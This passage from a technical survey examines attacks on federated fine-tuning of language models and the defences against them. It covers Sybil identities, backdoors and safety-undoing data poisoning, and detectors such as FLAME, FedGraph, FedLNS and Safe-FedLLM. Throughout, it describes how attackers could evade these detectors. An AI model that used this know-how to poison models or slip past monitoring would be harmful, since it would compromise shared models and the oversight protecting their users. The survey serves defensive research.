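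Beta reputation also counts every bad round equally, however much damage it does. An attacker can therefore offset a few harmful rounds with many good ones, which take little effort. If the server excludes clients with a reputation below 0.5, a client can fail almost half of its tests indefinitely. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would reduce this to one test in five, but would also exclude honest clients that the test wrongly flags more than 20% of the time.

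### Fresh identities

A client with a bad reputation may be able to escape it by registering again. In Jia and colleagues' system, a newcomer starts with a score of 0.5, so any client with a lower score would benefit from a new account. Under KeTS, a newcomer starts with the maximum score, so a new account would restore all the trust a client had lost. FLARE avoids the problem by assuming that clients cannot forge identities.

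Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a model of online communities. Many players with limited lifetimes meet at random, can change identities at will, and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have a good record. This is wasteful, because most newcomers may be honest. But Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium leads to significantly more cooperation. A community can't treat newcomers well and also punish cheats effectively, because the cheats will return under new identities.

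An attacker can also use many identities at once. Suppose ten honest clients each have a reputation of 0.85 and newcomers start at 0.5. If the server weights updates by reputation alone, an attacker can get half the total weight by opening 17 new accounts, without first behaving honestly in any round.

John Douceur, who introduced the term "Sybil attack" in a 2002 paper, argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. Participants could ask each account to solve a computational puzzle, for example, but someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could solve ten puzzles at once. Making the puzzles harder would exclude the weakest participants first.

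Reputations based on participants' ratings of each other can also be vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful reputation rule can resist these attacks if it uses only the pattern of ratings and treats all participants alike. An attacker can create enough accounts to copy the whole network, with one of them in the position of the most trusted member. Because the copy has the same pattern of ratings as the original, that account must get the same score as the member it copies.

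The proof does not apply if reputation starts with one trusted participant and spreads only through chains of ratings from that participant. In most federations the server could be that participant, and it usually rates the clients itself, so fake accounts cannot rate each other. Each fake account can still earn a good reputation by training honestly. FoolsGold, an anomaly detector, looks for fake accounts by checking for similar updates.

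Jia and colleagues tested their voting system with 1,000 honest participants and 300 fake accounts. Weighting votes by reputation led to the right decision about a proposed model 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when each account had to solve a puzzle and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. The test covered only votes on models, not what the fake accounts could have done by sending poisoned updates.

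### Making a reputation costly to replace

**Verified identity.** Hospitals under contract can't easily return under new names, so they keep their reputations. A group open to the public has to check identities some other way. Ford and Strauss (2008) propose "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each real person can obtain one online identity without revealing a name. Friedman and Resnick consider identifiers that are free but cannot be replaced. Either method would limit an attacker to the identities of people who cooperate or whose accounts it has stolen. Neither would help against an attacker who breaks into a hospital with a good record, because the identity is genuine and the attacker inherits its reputation.

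**Deposits.** A server can also require a deposit that clients lose if they misbehave, as the crowdsourcing system of Bouchiha and Blanc allows. Deposits make each fake account cost money, but honest clients also lose money when they are wrongly flagged. Suppose the server keeps the deposit whenever Multi-Krum flags a client, with a detection rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 25%. To deter an attacker who would gain $1,000 from one attack, the deposit must be at least $1,042. An honest client would then lose about $260 per round on average. The server could wait for several flags before keeping the deposit, but that would give the attacker several rounds to attack without penalty. The value of a backdoor is also hard to estimate, and a deposit large enough to deter a wealthy attacker would keep out small clinics.

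The server can put newcomers on probation, giving them little or no weight until they have a record. Jia and colleagues let new identities train but bar them for 100 cycles from coordinating the combination of updates and from the most important votes. Open training networks that rate participants over time also make newcomers earn their influence. An attacker can get through probation by training honestly, but must pay for the computing power each account uses.

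In a short fine-tuning run, probation can waste much of what a client could contribute. If a client takes part in only 20 rounds, as in the experiment of Ye and colleagues, a ten-round probation wastes half of its contribution. A two-round probation would keep most of that contribution, but two results are too few to distinguish an honest client from an attacker when the detector is as noisy as the ones above.

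## Anomaly detection among client updates

A reputation score repeats the mistakes of the test it is based on, which is often an anomaly detector. Designers of these detectors disagree about how to recognize an attacker. Most assume that honest updates resemble each other and that malicious ones are outliers. Others assume that malicious updates are unusually similar to each other because the attackers share a goal. Only the first kind of detector would flag the Basque clinic.

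### Looking for outliers

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) compares the directions of clients' updates using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points and labels the rest as outliers. The server drops the updates outside the main group, shortens any remaining ones that are unusually long, and adds random noise to the result. HDBSCAN does not need a fixed number of groups. If the server always divided the updates into two groups, an attacker planting two different backdoors could probably get the updates carrying one of them grouped with the honest updates.

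Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls both the direction and the length of an update can make it arbitrarily hard to detect. Their defense, FLAME, uses clustering only to remove the most damaging updates and relies on noise to erase what remains of a backdoor. The right amount of noise is hard to find for a large language model. When Chen and colleagues tested FLAME's noise on its own, backdoors still succeeded 47% to 87% of the time. Adding more noise stopped all of them but made the model write gibberish.

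*FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) treats each client's weight matrices like images and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. The server clusters the clients by only the low-frequency waves, which contain most of the signal, and averages the models in the largest cluster. Fereidooni and colleagues consider these waves robust against manipulation, which seems doubtful. The transform is linear and reversible, so an attacker could change only the high-frequency waves without affecting the clustering. The order of the neurons in a weight matrix is also arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for a backdoor to show up at low frequencies.

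DnC, short for "divide and conquer", looks for the direction in which the updates vary most. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, reason that a malicious update must deviate strongly in some direction to do damage. Their server picks 10,000 parameters at random, finds the direction $v$ of greatest variance among the clients, and gives each client the outlier score

$$s_k = \langle \Delta_k - \bar{\Delta},\, v \rangle^2,$$

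where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update. It then removes as many of the highest-scoring clients as it expects attackers. Suppose nine clients send (1, 0) and a tenth sends (1, 3). The average is (1, 0.3) and $v$ is (0, 1), so the tenth client scores 7.29 and the others 0.09. The tenth client could equally be an attacker or the Basque clinic.

On CIFAR-10, with IID data across clients and 20% of them malicious, DnC limited the largest loss of accuracy to 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 under the best earlier rule. On non-IID data, consisting of handwriting from many writers, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report a substantial advantage only against attackers who could not see the honest updates. The server's operator also has to guess the number of attackers, and DnC removes that many clients even in a round without an attack.

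DnC can provably separate malicious and honest updates if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the malicious share and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within each group in any direction. If 20% of updates are malicious, the averages must be at least about $5.5\,\sigma$ apart. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that attackers who stayed closer had no effect on accuracy, but they studied only attacks on overall accuracy. A backdoor could work with a much smaller shift if honest clients' data doesn't counteract it.

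FLDetector, as described in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), predicts each client's model from its earlier ones and flags the client if the actual model differs greatly from the prediction over several rounds. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping its clients' models predictable. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, point out that earlier attacks kept malicious clients consistent with each other only within a round, and they propose an attack that stays consistent across rounds. In the experiments of *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), FLDetector often failed to identify the malicious clients, which the paper attributes to non-IID data. *FedRecover* (2022) notes that this kind of detector needs many updates before it can flag a client with confidence, by which time the attackers have often poisoned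 the model and the server has to repair it.

### How outlier detectors fared on language models

FLAME and FreqFed did worse than chance when Chen and colleagues tested them on Llama2-7B-Chat with four of ten clients malicious. The attackers wanted the model to respond with negative sentiment. The table averages the results over five backdoor methods, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

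| Defence | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged | Malicious share of the clients kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FLAME | 19% | 49.5% | 52% |
| FreqFed | 23% | 52% | 51% |
| FedGraph | 95.5% | 2.3% | 3% |

(The paper gives FLAME's average as 15.9%, but the five figures it lists average 19%.)

Only about 20% of the clients that FLAME flagged were malicious, which is worse than flagging at random, since 40% of all clients were malicious. FLAME and FreqFed both removed mostly honest clients, which turned the malicious minority into a slight majority. Against a backdoor whose trigger has several parts, FreqFed caught 1% of the attackers and flagged 62% of the honest clients, and the backdoor succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% under FedAvg. Presumably the malicious updates formed the largest cluster, and the server kept it.

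The geometric median did not help much either. Under RFA, a rule based on it, backdoors succeeded between 47% and 91% of the time.

### Looking for excessive agreement

FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reverses the assumption and is designed for an attacker with many accounts. To show how much a second account can help, they first gave ten honest clients images of a different digit each and gave the attacker's accounts 1s labelled as 7s. The trained model classified 36% of 1s as 7s with one malicious account and 96% with two. The second account had such a large effect because only one honest client held correctly labelled 1s.

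In FoolsGold, the server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, which averages out some of the random variation between rounds, and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of sums. The more a client resembles its closest match, the less weight it gets. Honest clients sometimes resemble an attacker by accident, so FoolsGold includes a correction that Fung and colleagues call pardoning. Suppose two fake accounts have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and an honest client has a cosine of 0.3 with one of them and less with everyone else. The server multiplies the honest client's 0.3 by 0.3/0.9, which gives 0.1. The honest client's weight is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and each fake account's is 0.1, before a final step that pushes the weights further apart.

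FoolsGold works without an honest majority or an estimate of the number of attackers, but it needs at least one honest client with data for every class, and the server must see each client's update. (A later section covers IndexGuard and other methods for servers that cannot see individual updates.) *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. 10,000 clients require about 50 million comparisons.

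The method assumes that attackers' updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. This assumption fails when there is only one attacker or when honest clients have similar data. If five branches of one clinic use the same templates for their notes, their updates could be as similar as those of five fake accounts, and the server would reduce the weight of all five. Fung and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of images, network records and product reviews. Clients that fine-tune the same language model may send more similar updates than clients that each hold images of a different digit, since they could all be teaching the model the same response format.

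### FedGraph

Chen and colleagues developed FedGraph specifically for language models fine-tuned with LoRA. In each round, the server calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of updates and links two clients if it is above 0.8. It then describes each client's position in the resulting graph with three numbers:

- Degree centrality is the number of clients it is linked to.
- Betweenness centrality measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients.
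- Closeness centrality is higher the shorter its paths to the other clients are.

These three numbers replace an update of 16.8 million parameters. The server uses HDBSCAN to group clients with similar numbers and requires a group to contain more than half the clients. It gives zero weight to every client outside that group.

FedGraph can assume that attackers cluster together and still keep the largest cluster because it clusters the clients' positions in the graph instead of their updates. Chen and colleagues give two examples with four attackers and six honest clients.

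| Honest updates | Attackers' degree, betweenness, closeness | Honest clients' degree, betweenness, closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 3, 0, 0.34 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Similar | 3, 0, 0.33 to 0.36 | 5, 0, 0.64 to 0.67 |

When the honest updates are scattered, no honest client has any links, so all six have the same three numbers and form the majority cluster even though their updates have little in common. When the honest updates are similar, the honest clients also agree with each other, so agreement does not distinguish the attackers, who have fewer links only because there are fewer of them. In that case FedGraph works like a majority vote, whereas FoolsGold would probably have reduced the weight of all ten clients.

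The method is less reliable when only some honest clients have similar updates. Suppose three honest clinics write in Spanish, two in Catalan and one in Basque, and only clinics that share a language have similar updates. The Spanish clinics each have a degree of 2, the Catalan clinics 1 and the Basque clinic 0, while four attackers each have a degree of 3. The six honest clinics do not all have the same position. The Spanish clinics are closer to the attackers than to the Basque clinic, so HDBSCAN might group them with the attackers.

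Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph on Llama2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. Half of each malicious client's data was poisoned. FedGraph caught 95.5% of attackers and flagged 2.33% of honest clients on the negative-sentiment task with the Llama model. The paper's abstract presents these figures as overall averages, but they come from that task and model alone. On the same task, backdoors succeeded at most 4% of the time on any of the three models.

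Some attacks remained effective on other tasks, despite the abstract's claim that FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10%. A backdoor that depends on the current year made the Llama model answer 21% of harmful requests and refuse 15% of harmless ones. Another, triggered by a topic, caused refusals 18% of the time. Mistral still answered up to 18% of harmful requests.

When the attack aimed to make the model misclassify the sentiment of film reviews, its success rate under FedGraph across the three models was between 29% and 50% with the trigger and between 30% and 50% without it. The trigger raised the rate by at most 12 points, compared with 22 to 30 points on the Llama model under FedAvg. Most of the misclassifications still counted as successes were therefore probably ordinary errors by a poor classifier.

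FedGraph is worse at detecting a lone attacker, as its premise would suggest. With one malicious client in ten, it caught the attacker in 30% to 40% of cases and wrongly flagged about 12% of honest clients, so roughly three out of four flags were false. The backdoors succeeded at most 1% of the time, but three of the five had also failed under plain averaging (FedAvg). A lone attacker might do better in a longer run. With three malicious clients, FedGraph caught only 17% of those using the year-based backdoor, which succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 31% under FedAvg.

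Chen and colleagues argue that attackers face a trade-off, because using fewer clients or less poisoned data also weakens the attack. They did not test attackers who made their updates differ from each other. Attackers whose updates all had cosines below 0.8 would have no links, so they would look like the scattered honest clients in the first example.

The experiments also provide little evidence about clients with very different data, because Chen and colleagues varied the length of the clients' texts, not their language or subject. Even so, in their most uneven setting, the share of attackers caught fell to 85%, and to 56% for the year-based backdoor.

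It is also unclear how useful the protected models were. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and a model that guesses uniformly among 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1,000. The reported perplexity is 353 under FedGraph and 255,749 under FedAvg. The FedAvg figure is worse than guessing at random from any of the three models' vocabularies, and the FedGraph figure is still very poor for a model with 7 billion parameters.

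### FedLNS

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines only the part of each update that affects the model's normalisation layers. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses these layers to keep its internal values on a similar scale. Each layer has a few trainable parameters that rescale, and in some models shift, those values. Llama2-7B has 266,240 such parameters, or 0.004% of the model. The server records how much each client's training changed these parameters, and this record is the client's signature.

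A history bank stores the latest signature of every client that has taken part. For each normalisation parameter $j$, the server finds the median change $m_j$ in the bank and the median distance $d_j$ from that median. It then standardises the change $s_{k,j}$ made by client $k$:

$$z_{k,j} = \frac{s_{k,j} - m_j}{d_j}$$

If the median change is 0.02 and the median distance 0.01, a client that changes the parameter by 0.05 gets a value of 3.

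The server then tests whether the clients in the current round look like one group or two. It fits a single bell-shaped distribution and a mixture of two to their standardised signatures, then compares the fits using a criterion that penalises the mixture's extra parameters. The server keeps every client if the single distribution scores better. Otherwise, it keeps the group whose signatures are closer to the bank's medians, even if that group is smaller.

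The bank's medians come from many more clients than a single round includes, which is an advantage over methods that rely on a majority in each round. In the paper's tests, the server drew 20 of 200 clients per round, and up to 80 of the 200 were malicious. With 80 malicious clients, about 12% of rounds would have more malicious clients than honest ones. By contrast, screening starts once the bank contains 100 clients, and the chance that at least half of those are malicious is only about 0.3%.

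Li, Park and colleagues trained three small models from scratch, with clients that replaced every word the model had to predict with a random one. The table gives perplexity (lower is better), averaged over three runs. Multi-Krum was the best of the other defences in every row.

| Model and data | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg, 40% malicious | Multi-Krum, 40% malicious | FedLNS, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
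| GPT-style, IID | 1,243 | 1,591 | 1,450 | 1,282 |
| GPT-style, non-IID | 1,211 | 1,596 | 1,580 | 1,287 |
| BERT-style, IID | 660 | 795 | 726 | 698 |
| BERT-style, non-IID | 576 | 732 | 804 | 658 |
| LLaMA-style, IID | 213 | 287 | 229 | 217 |
| LLaMA-style, non-IID | 215 | 289 | 233 | 220 |

FedLNS performed best throughout, and on the GPT-style and LLaMA-style models it removed most of the damage from the attack. Unlike Multi-Krum, it was not given the number of malicious clients. The result for the BERT-style model on non-IID data is less certain, because perplexity varied between runs by more than the difference between FedLNS and FedAvg. On the same data without an attack, FedLNS had a higher perplexity than FedAvg (644 versus 576), probably because it excluded honest clients.

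If honest clients form two groups, such as Spanish and Basque clinics, the test could split them and drop the less typical group. Letting the test keep every client made little difference, since a version that always split the clients in two gave almost the same results.

These models differ greatly from a fine-tuned Llama2-7B. At a perplexity of about 1,200, the GPT-style model had probably learned little more than which tokens are common. Random target words are also a crude form of poisoning. The experiments did not include backdoors, and the number of attackers FedLNS caught was not reported.

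The paper reports that filling the bank further before screening begins improves early results. With 40% of clients malicious, the LLaMA-style model's perplexity over the first ten rounds of screening was 2,408 when screening started immediately and 610 when the server first waited for 150 clients. Perplexity fell nearly as much with no malicious clients, from 2,258 to 617, so better detection cannot be the reason. Perhaps the model was already training while the bank filled, although the published algorithm leaves it unchanged until screening begins.

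FedLNS would also not work with ordinary LoRA, because LoRA leaves the normalisation layers frozen and every client's signature would be zero. A federation could train those layers as well. For Llama2-7B with rank-8 adapters, this would add about 6% to the data each client sends.

The threat model leaves out Sybil clients, clients that return under new identities, and attackers who shape their normalisation parameters to look honest. The last omission is the most serious. Li, Park and colleagues show that changing the normalisation parameters directly affects which tokens the model prefers, but their formula has a second term for all the other parameters. An attacker could do damage through those other parameters while keeping its signature normal-looking.

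### From a flag to a trust score

An anomaly flag becomes a trust score once the server uses it to set a client's weight. FLAME, FreqFed and DnC give a client either a normal weight or none. FedGraph allows degrees of trust. It weights each client by how strongly it belongs to the main cluster, which HDBSCAN calculates along with the clusters. FoolsGold's scores are also continuous.

The server can also pass the flags to a reputation system. With FLAME's flags from the language-model test, Beta reputations would settle around 0.81 for attackers and 0.51 for honest clients. FedGraph's flags would result in reputations of around 0.05 for attackers and 0.98 for honest clients.

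Where attackers are rare, most flags are false even with a good detector. Li, Park and colleagues derive a formula for what those mistakes cost. It limits how far the direction of training can be from the one that all honest clients together would choose:

$$\text{error} \le (1 - \mu)\,\chi + 2G\mu + \varrho$$

Here $\mu$ is the weight of the malicious clients that the server kept, $G$ bounds the size of the gradients, and $\varrho$ accounts for the drift from clients training for several steps. The term $\chi$ measures the effect of false flags as the distance between the average gradient of the remaining honest clients and that of all honest clients.

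Suppose nine clinics have a gradient of 0, the Basque clinic has a gradient of 1, and an eleventh client is malicious. All clients have equal weight, $G$ is 1 and there is no drift. If the server keeps everyone, the limit on the error is 0.18. If it excludes both the attacker and the Basque clinic, the limit is 0.10, and the error equals this limit in every round because the model never learns from the Basque notes. If it excludes the Basque clinic but keeps the attacker, the limit rises to 0.29. FLAME and FreqFed often made this last mistake in the language-model test.

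## Whether harmful fine-tuning can be told from honest fine-tuning

A trust score based on updates works only if malicious updates differ measurably from honest ones. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that they don't when the attacker wants to undo a model's safety training. Tao and colleagues repeated much of the experiment on newer models and found that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of update almost perfectly. Both results may be right, because comparing clients only with each other can miss a difference that is easy to detect with prior information about malicious updates.

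### Why harmful updates might look honest

The argument of Ye and colleagues has three steps:

1. Honest and harmful data teach nearly the same thing. Honest clients train on ordinary questions with helpful answers, and malicious clients train on dangerous questions with equally helpful answers. Both teach the model to answer directly and in detail.
2. Clients with similar objectives send similar updates.
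3. Existing defences compare updates, so they cannot separate these clients.

By contrast, in older attacks on image classifiers, a client that labels cats as dogs pulls the model away from what honest clients are teaching it, so its update stands out.

The claim about objectives leaves out refusals. Ye and colleagues started from the pre-trained version of Llama2-7B, which has no safety training, and after honest federated training it refused 83% of harmful requests. The honest data must therefore have included enough refusals to teach this. Those examples train the model to refuse harmful requests, while malicious clients train it to comply, although refusals are presumably a small share of the data.

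Ye and colleagues found evidence that honest and harmful updates look alike. They trained ten clients on five datasets, three honest and two harmful, with two clients per dataset. In round 100, the last round, the cosine similarities between updates showed no clusters. Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

### Six defences against harmful data

In the main experiments, seven honest clients each held 500 examples from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. Three malicious clients each held 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs, which were taken from the public safety dataset BeaverTails or written by another language model. The server sampled three of the ten clients in each of 100 rounds. The attack requires only that a client can choose its own training data.

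Ye and colleagues then gave the model harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and measured safety in two main ways. The first is a rule-based test that checks for stock refusal phrases. The second is MD-Judge, a language model trained to classify responses as safe or unsafe, which usually gives lower scores than the rule-based test. The table shows the percentage of responses that MD-Judge classified as safe. The last three rows are for a repair method described below.

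| | BeaverTails, LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails, WildChat | Generated, LMSYS-Chat | Generated, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 66.2 | 43.3 | 66.2 | 43.3 |
| FedAvg, attacked | 26.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Best of six defences | 27.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 10.2 |
| Repair, existing dataset | 44.2 | 17.5 | 34.3 | 13.3 |
| Repair, data from another model | 84.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 72.5 |
| Repair, data from the model itself | 72.9 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 62.1 |

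The six defences were Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, DnC, FoolsGold and residual-based reweighting, which reduces the weight of clients whose parameters lie far from a fitted line. None came close to restoring the safety of the unattacked model. The attack also left the model about as helpful as before. On a general test scored out of ten, the attacked models trained on LMSYS-Chat scored 4.14 and 4.19, compared with 4.19 without an attack, so an operator who tested only helpfulness would not have detected it.

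The abstract's summary of these results doesn't quite match the tables. According to the abstract, the attack reduced safety by 70% and existing defences recovered at most 4 points. In the tables, the largest fall was 54.8 points, or 83% in relative terms. The largest recovery in the table above is 5.4 points, and on the rule-based test DnC recovered 15 points, from 30.6% to 45.6%, which is still well below the unattacked model's 79.0%.

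The experiment's client sampling also put robust rules at a disadvantage. Three of the ten clients were malicious and three were drawn per round, so random selection would be expected to give the attackers a majority in about 18 of the 100 rounds. A rule that depends on an honest majority has no guarantee in those rounds, however distinctive the malicious updates are. Ye and colleagues also tested federations of 50 and 100 clients with the same malicious share, and Krum and DnC again recovered little.

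### Repairing the model after training

Ye and colleagues call filtering out malicious clients "currently unsolvable" and propose that the server repair the combined model instead. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which include ordinary questions with helpful answers and dangerous questions with refusals. The server can take the examples from an existing dataset or generate them with another language model or with the damaged model.

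The repair worked best with data from another model. With generated attack data and LMSYS-Chat, it raised the MD-Judge score from 11.4% to 83.1%, well above the 66.2% of an unattacked model. This gain of 71.7 points is larger than the maximum of 69 points given in the abstract. Existing data helped much less, and on WildChat it left the model far below its unattacked level.

The repair is ordinary safety training, so it works whether or not there was an attack. In the preprint of their paper, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) applied it to an unattacked WildChat model, and its safety rose from 43% to 75%. The aggregation rule also made little difference, as models trained under FedAvg and each of the six defences scored between 82% and 88% after repair.

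In another test in the preprint, half of the honest clients' data was code. The attack reduced safety from 42% to 7.5%, and repair raised it to 88%. The repaired model solved 17.7% of a set of programming problems, compared with 17.1% for the unattacked model, so the safety training did not measurably reduce its coding ability.

Repair cannot identify the malicious clients, who could poison the model again if federated training resumed. The server must also know which behaviour to restore. The repair data and the test both consisted of openly dangerous requests, which probably made the method look more general than it is. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients instead teach the model to refuse questions about a chosen topic. More refusal examples would not undo this, and ordinary examples would help only if some covered that topic.

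### Similar updates can still be separable

The weak point in the argument is the step from "similar" to "inseparable". Suppose two clinics write about heart disease and two about skin disease, and one clinic in each pair is malicious. They send these updates:

| Client | Update |
|---|---|
| Heart, honest | (3, 4, 0.2) |
| Heart, malicious | (3, 4, −0.2) |
| Skin, honest | (4, 3, 0.2) |
| Skin, malicious | (4, 3, −0.2) |

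The two heart clinics have a cosine similarity of 0.997, while the two honest clinics have a similarity of 0.960. A clustering algorithm would group the clinics by disease, and a distance-based rule would do no better. But the sign of the third number separates honest from malicious clinics perfectly. To use it, the server has to know that the third number matters, which it could learn from labelled examples.

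Tao and colleagues' defence, Safe-FedLLM, does this. Before the federation starts, the server simulates training with honest and malicious clients and records how each client's LoRA matrices change. It uses only the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, joins their changes into one long vector and scales it to length 1. A logistic regression then turns this vector $\tilde{x}$ into a probability that the client is malicious:

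$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights $a$ and the constant $c$ are learned from the labelled examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reported adapter size of 3.41 million numbers matches rank-8 adapters on the query and value projections. If that is the setup, the classifier uses 40,960 numbers, about 1.2% of the update.

When each example contains far more numbers than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. The plots in which Tao and colleagues show honest and malicious updates as separate groups are weak evidence because the plotting method uses the labels to choose the projection. The classifier's performance in later training runs is a much better test.

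### Three ways to turn the classifier into a weight

The server multiplies each client's data count by a weight based on the classifier's output. Tao and colleagues tested three versions.

**Step-Level.** The server classifies a client's progress after each of its ten local training steps and adds the ten results to Beta distribution counts that decay over time. The server normally receives only the final result, so clients would also have to report the earlier steps, and a dishonest client could falsify them.

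With Client-Level, the server classifies only the finished update, converts the probability that it is harmful into a weight, and averages this weight over all the rounds the client has joined. A probability of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.75, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.25. Even a probability of 1 gives 0.13, so a client still has some influence when the classifier is certain that its update is harmful. In a round with two honest clients at full weight, its share would be about 6% instead of a third.

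In **Shadow-Level**, each client also trains a second adapter, which only the classifier examines and which never becomes part of the shared model. If a share $\rho$ of the ten steps looks malicious, the client's weight is $(1-\rho)^7$. One suspicious step in ten reduces the weight to 0.48, and five reduce it to less than 0.01. The extra adapter doubles the number of parameters a client trains and, in the reported test, doubled its graphics memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes.

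In all three versions, the server discards a round if the average weight falls below 0.2. This protects the model when every client drawn is malicious.

### Results on Llama and Qwen

Tao and colleagues used the same datasets, number of clients and sampling as Ye and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of safe responses when three of ten clients are malicious, with BeaverTails as the harmful data and LMSYS-Chat as the honest data. LASA, a recent robust aggregation rule, discards part of each update and filters the rest layer by layer.

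| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B, rule-based | Llama 3.1 8B, MD-Judge | Qwen2.5-7B, rule-based | Qwen2.5-7B, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attackers | 90.8 | 75.8 | 97.7 | 96.2 |
| FedAvg | 51.7 | 14.8 | 60.8 | 44.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 11.4 | 60.4 | 43.5 |
| Residual reweighting | 53.1 | 12.1 | 60.8 | 45.0 |
| FLAME | 52.5 | 18.5 | 77.9 | 61.2 |
| FoolsGold | 53.3 | 18.1 | 72.1 | 61.0 |
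| DnC | 60.0 | 16.9 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 20.6 | 72.9 | 59.0 |
| LASA | 61.7 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 49.8 |
| Safe-FedLLM, Client-Level | 84.4 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 56.7 |
| Safe-FedLLM, Step-Level | 88.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 58.5 |
| Safe-FedLLM, Shadow-Level | 91.9 | 77.1 | 97.9 | 96.9 |

On Llama, the older defences did about as badly as Ye and colleagues had found. With WildChat as the honest data, all seven left the model slightly less safe than plain averaging did, as measured by MD-Judge. Safe-FedLLM, however, restored most or all of the lost safety, so at least one way of comparing updates can separate harmful from honest training.

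The Qwen results weaken the arguments on both sides. Four of the older defences beat Step-Level and Client-Level in the table, which is hard to explain if the classifier had found a reliable sign of harmful training. With the other three pairs of datasets, those two versions reached 83% to 98% on the rule-based test. But the older defences also recovered far more than we would expect from Ye and colleagues' argument. Tao and colleagues report that FLAME raised MD-Judge's score from 31% to 69% with generated harmful data and LMSYS-Chat. Either the older defences excluded malicious clients more often than honest ones, or they helped by slowing down all training. It is unclear which, because the paper doesn't give their detection rates.

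Safe-FedLLM's detection rates on Llama are very good. With 30% of clients malicious, Client-Level caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged 2.5% to 7.5% of honest ones, depending on the datasets. Shadow-Level made no mistakes. But these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 60 updates per run, from three clients in each of the first 20 rounds. A false positive rate of 7.5% would then mean three mistakes among 40 honest updates. At the same false positive rate, 88% of flags would be false if only 1% of clients were malicious.

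Even near-perfect detection doesn't guarantee a safe model. When half the clients were malicious and the honest ones held WildChat, Shadow-Level caught at least 99% of malicious steps with no false alarms. MD-Judge rated only 37% to 42% of the responses safe, compared with about 53% for a federation of ten honest clients. The likely reason is that five honest clients provide only half as many examples of refusals as ten.

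### What the classifier depends on

Safe-FedLLM shows that a server can detect this attack if it has the right base model, the right starting point for the adapter, and examples of the attack. Its usefulness in a real federation depends on how often those conditions hold.

Safe-FedLLM needs labelled attack samples and a separately trained classifier, which Li and colleagues consider a drawback. Their own method, FedLNS, needs neither, but they tested it against random target words, not harmful answers. Labelled harmful answers are easy to find in public safety datasets, but unlabelled attacks remain a problem. A client that teaches the model to refuse questions about one topic, as in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, does nearly the opposite of what the classifier learned to recognise. Honest clients in that study also trained on some refusals, so their objectives overlapped with the attacker's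 here too.

Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on different examples from those used in the federation, but drew both from the same datasets. They report no test with an unfamiliar kind of attack. Each run also paired one honest dataset with one harmful one, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the datasets rather than the harm. BeaverTails labels each example as safe or unsafe, so a simple check would be to have honest clients train on the safe ones. If the classifier flagged those clients, it would be recognising BeaverTails. It might then also flag the clinic that writes in Basque, whose updates resemble nothing in its training data.

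**The starting point.** All clients must begin with the same random adapter that the server used to train the classifier. The reason lies in how LoRA learns. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradient for $B$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = G A^\top,$$

so the direction in which $B$ moves depends on $A$ as well as on the data. Take $G = (2, -1)$. If $A$ starts as (1, 0), the gradient for $B$ is 2, but if $A$ starts as (0, 1), it is −1. The same data would push $B$ in opposite directions.

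Tao and colleagues consider a shared starting point difficult to guarantee in practice. This may be less of a problem than they suggest, because the server sends out the initial adapter and could reuse the previous one. Changing the base model is more troublesome, since the server would have to simulate the attack again and train a new classifier.

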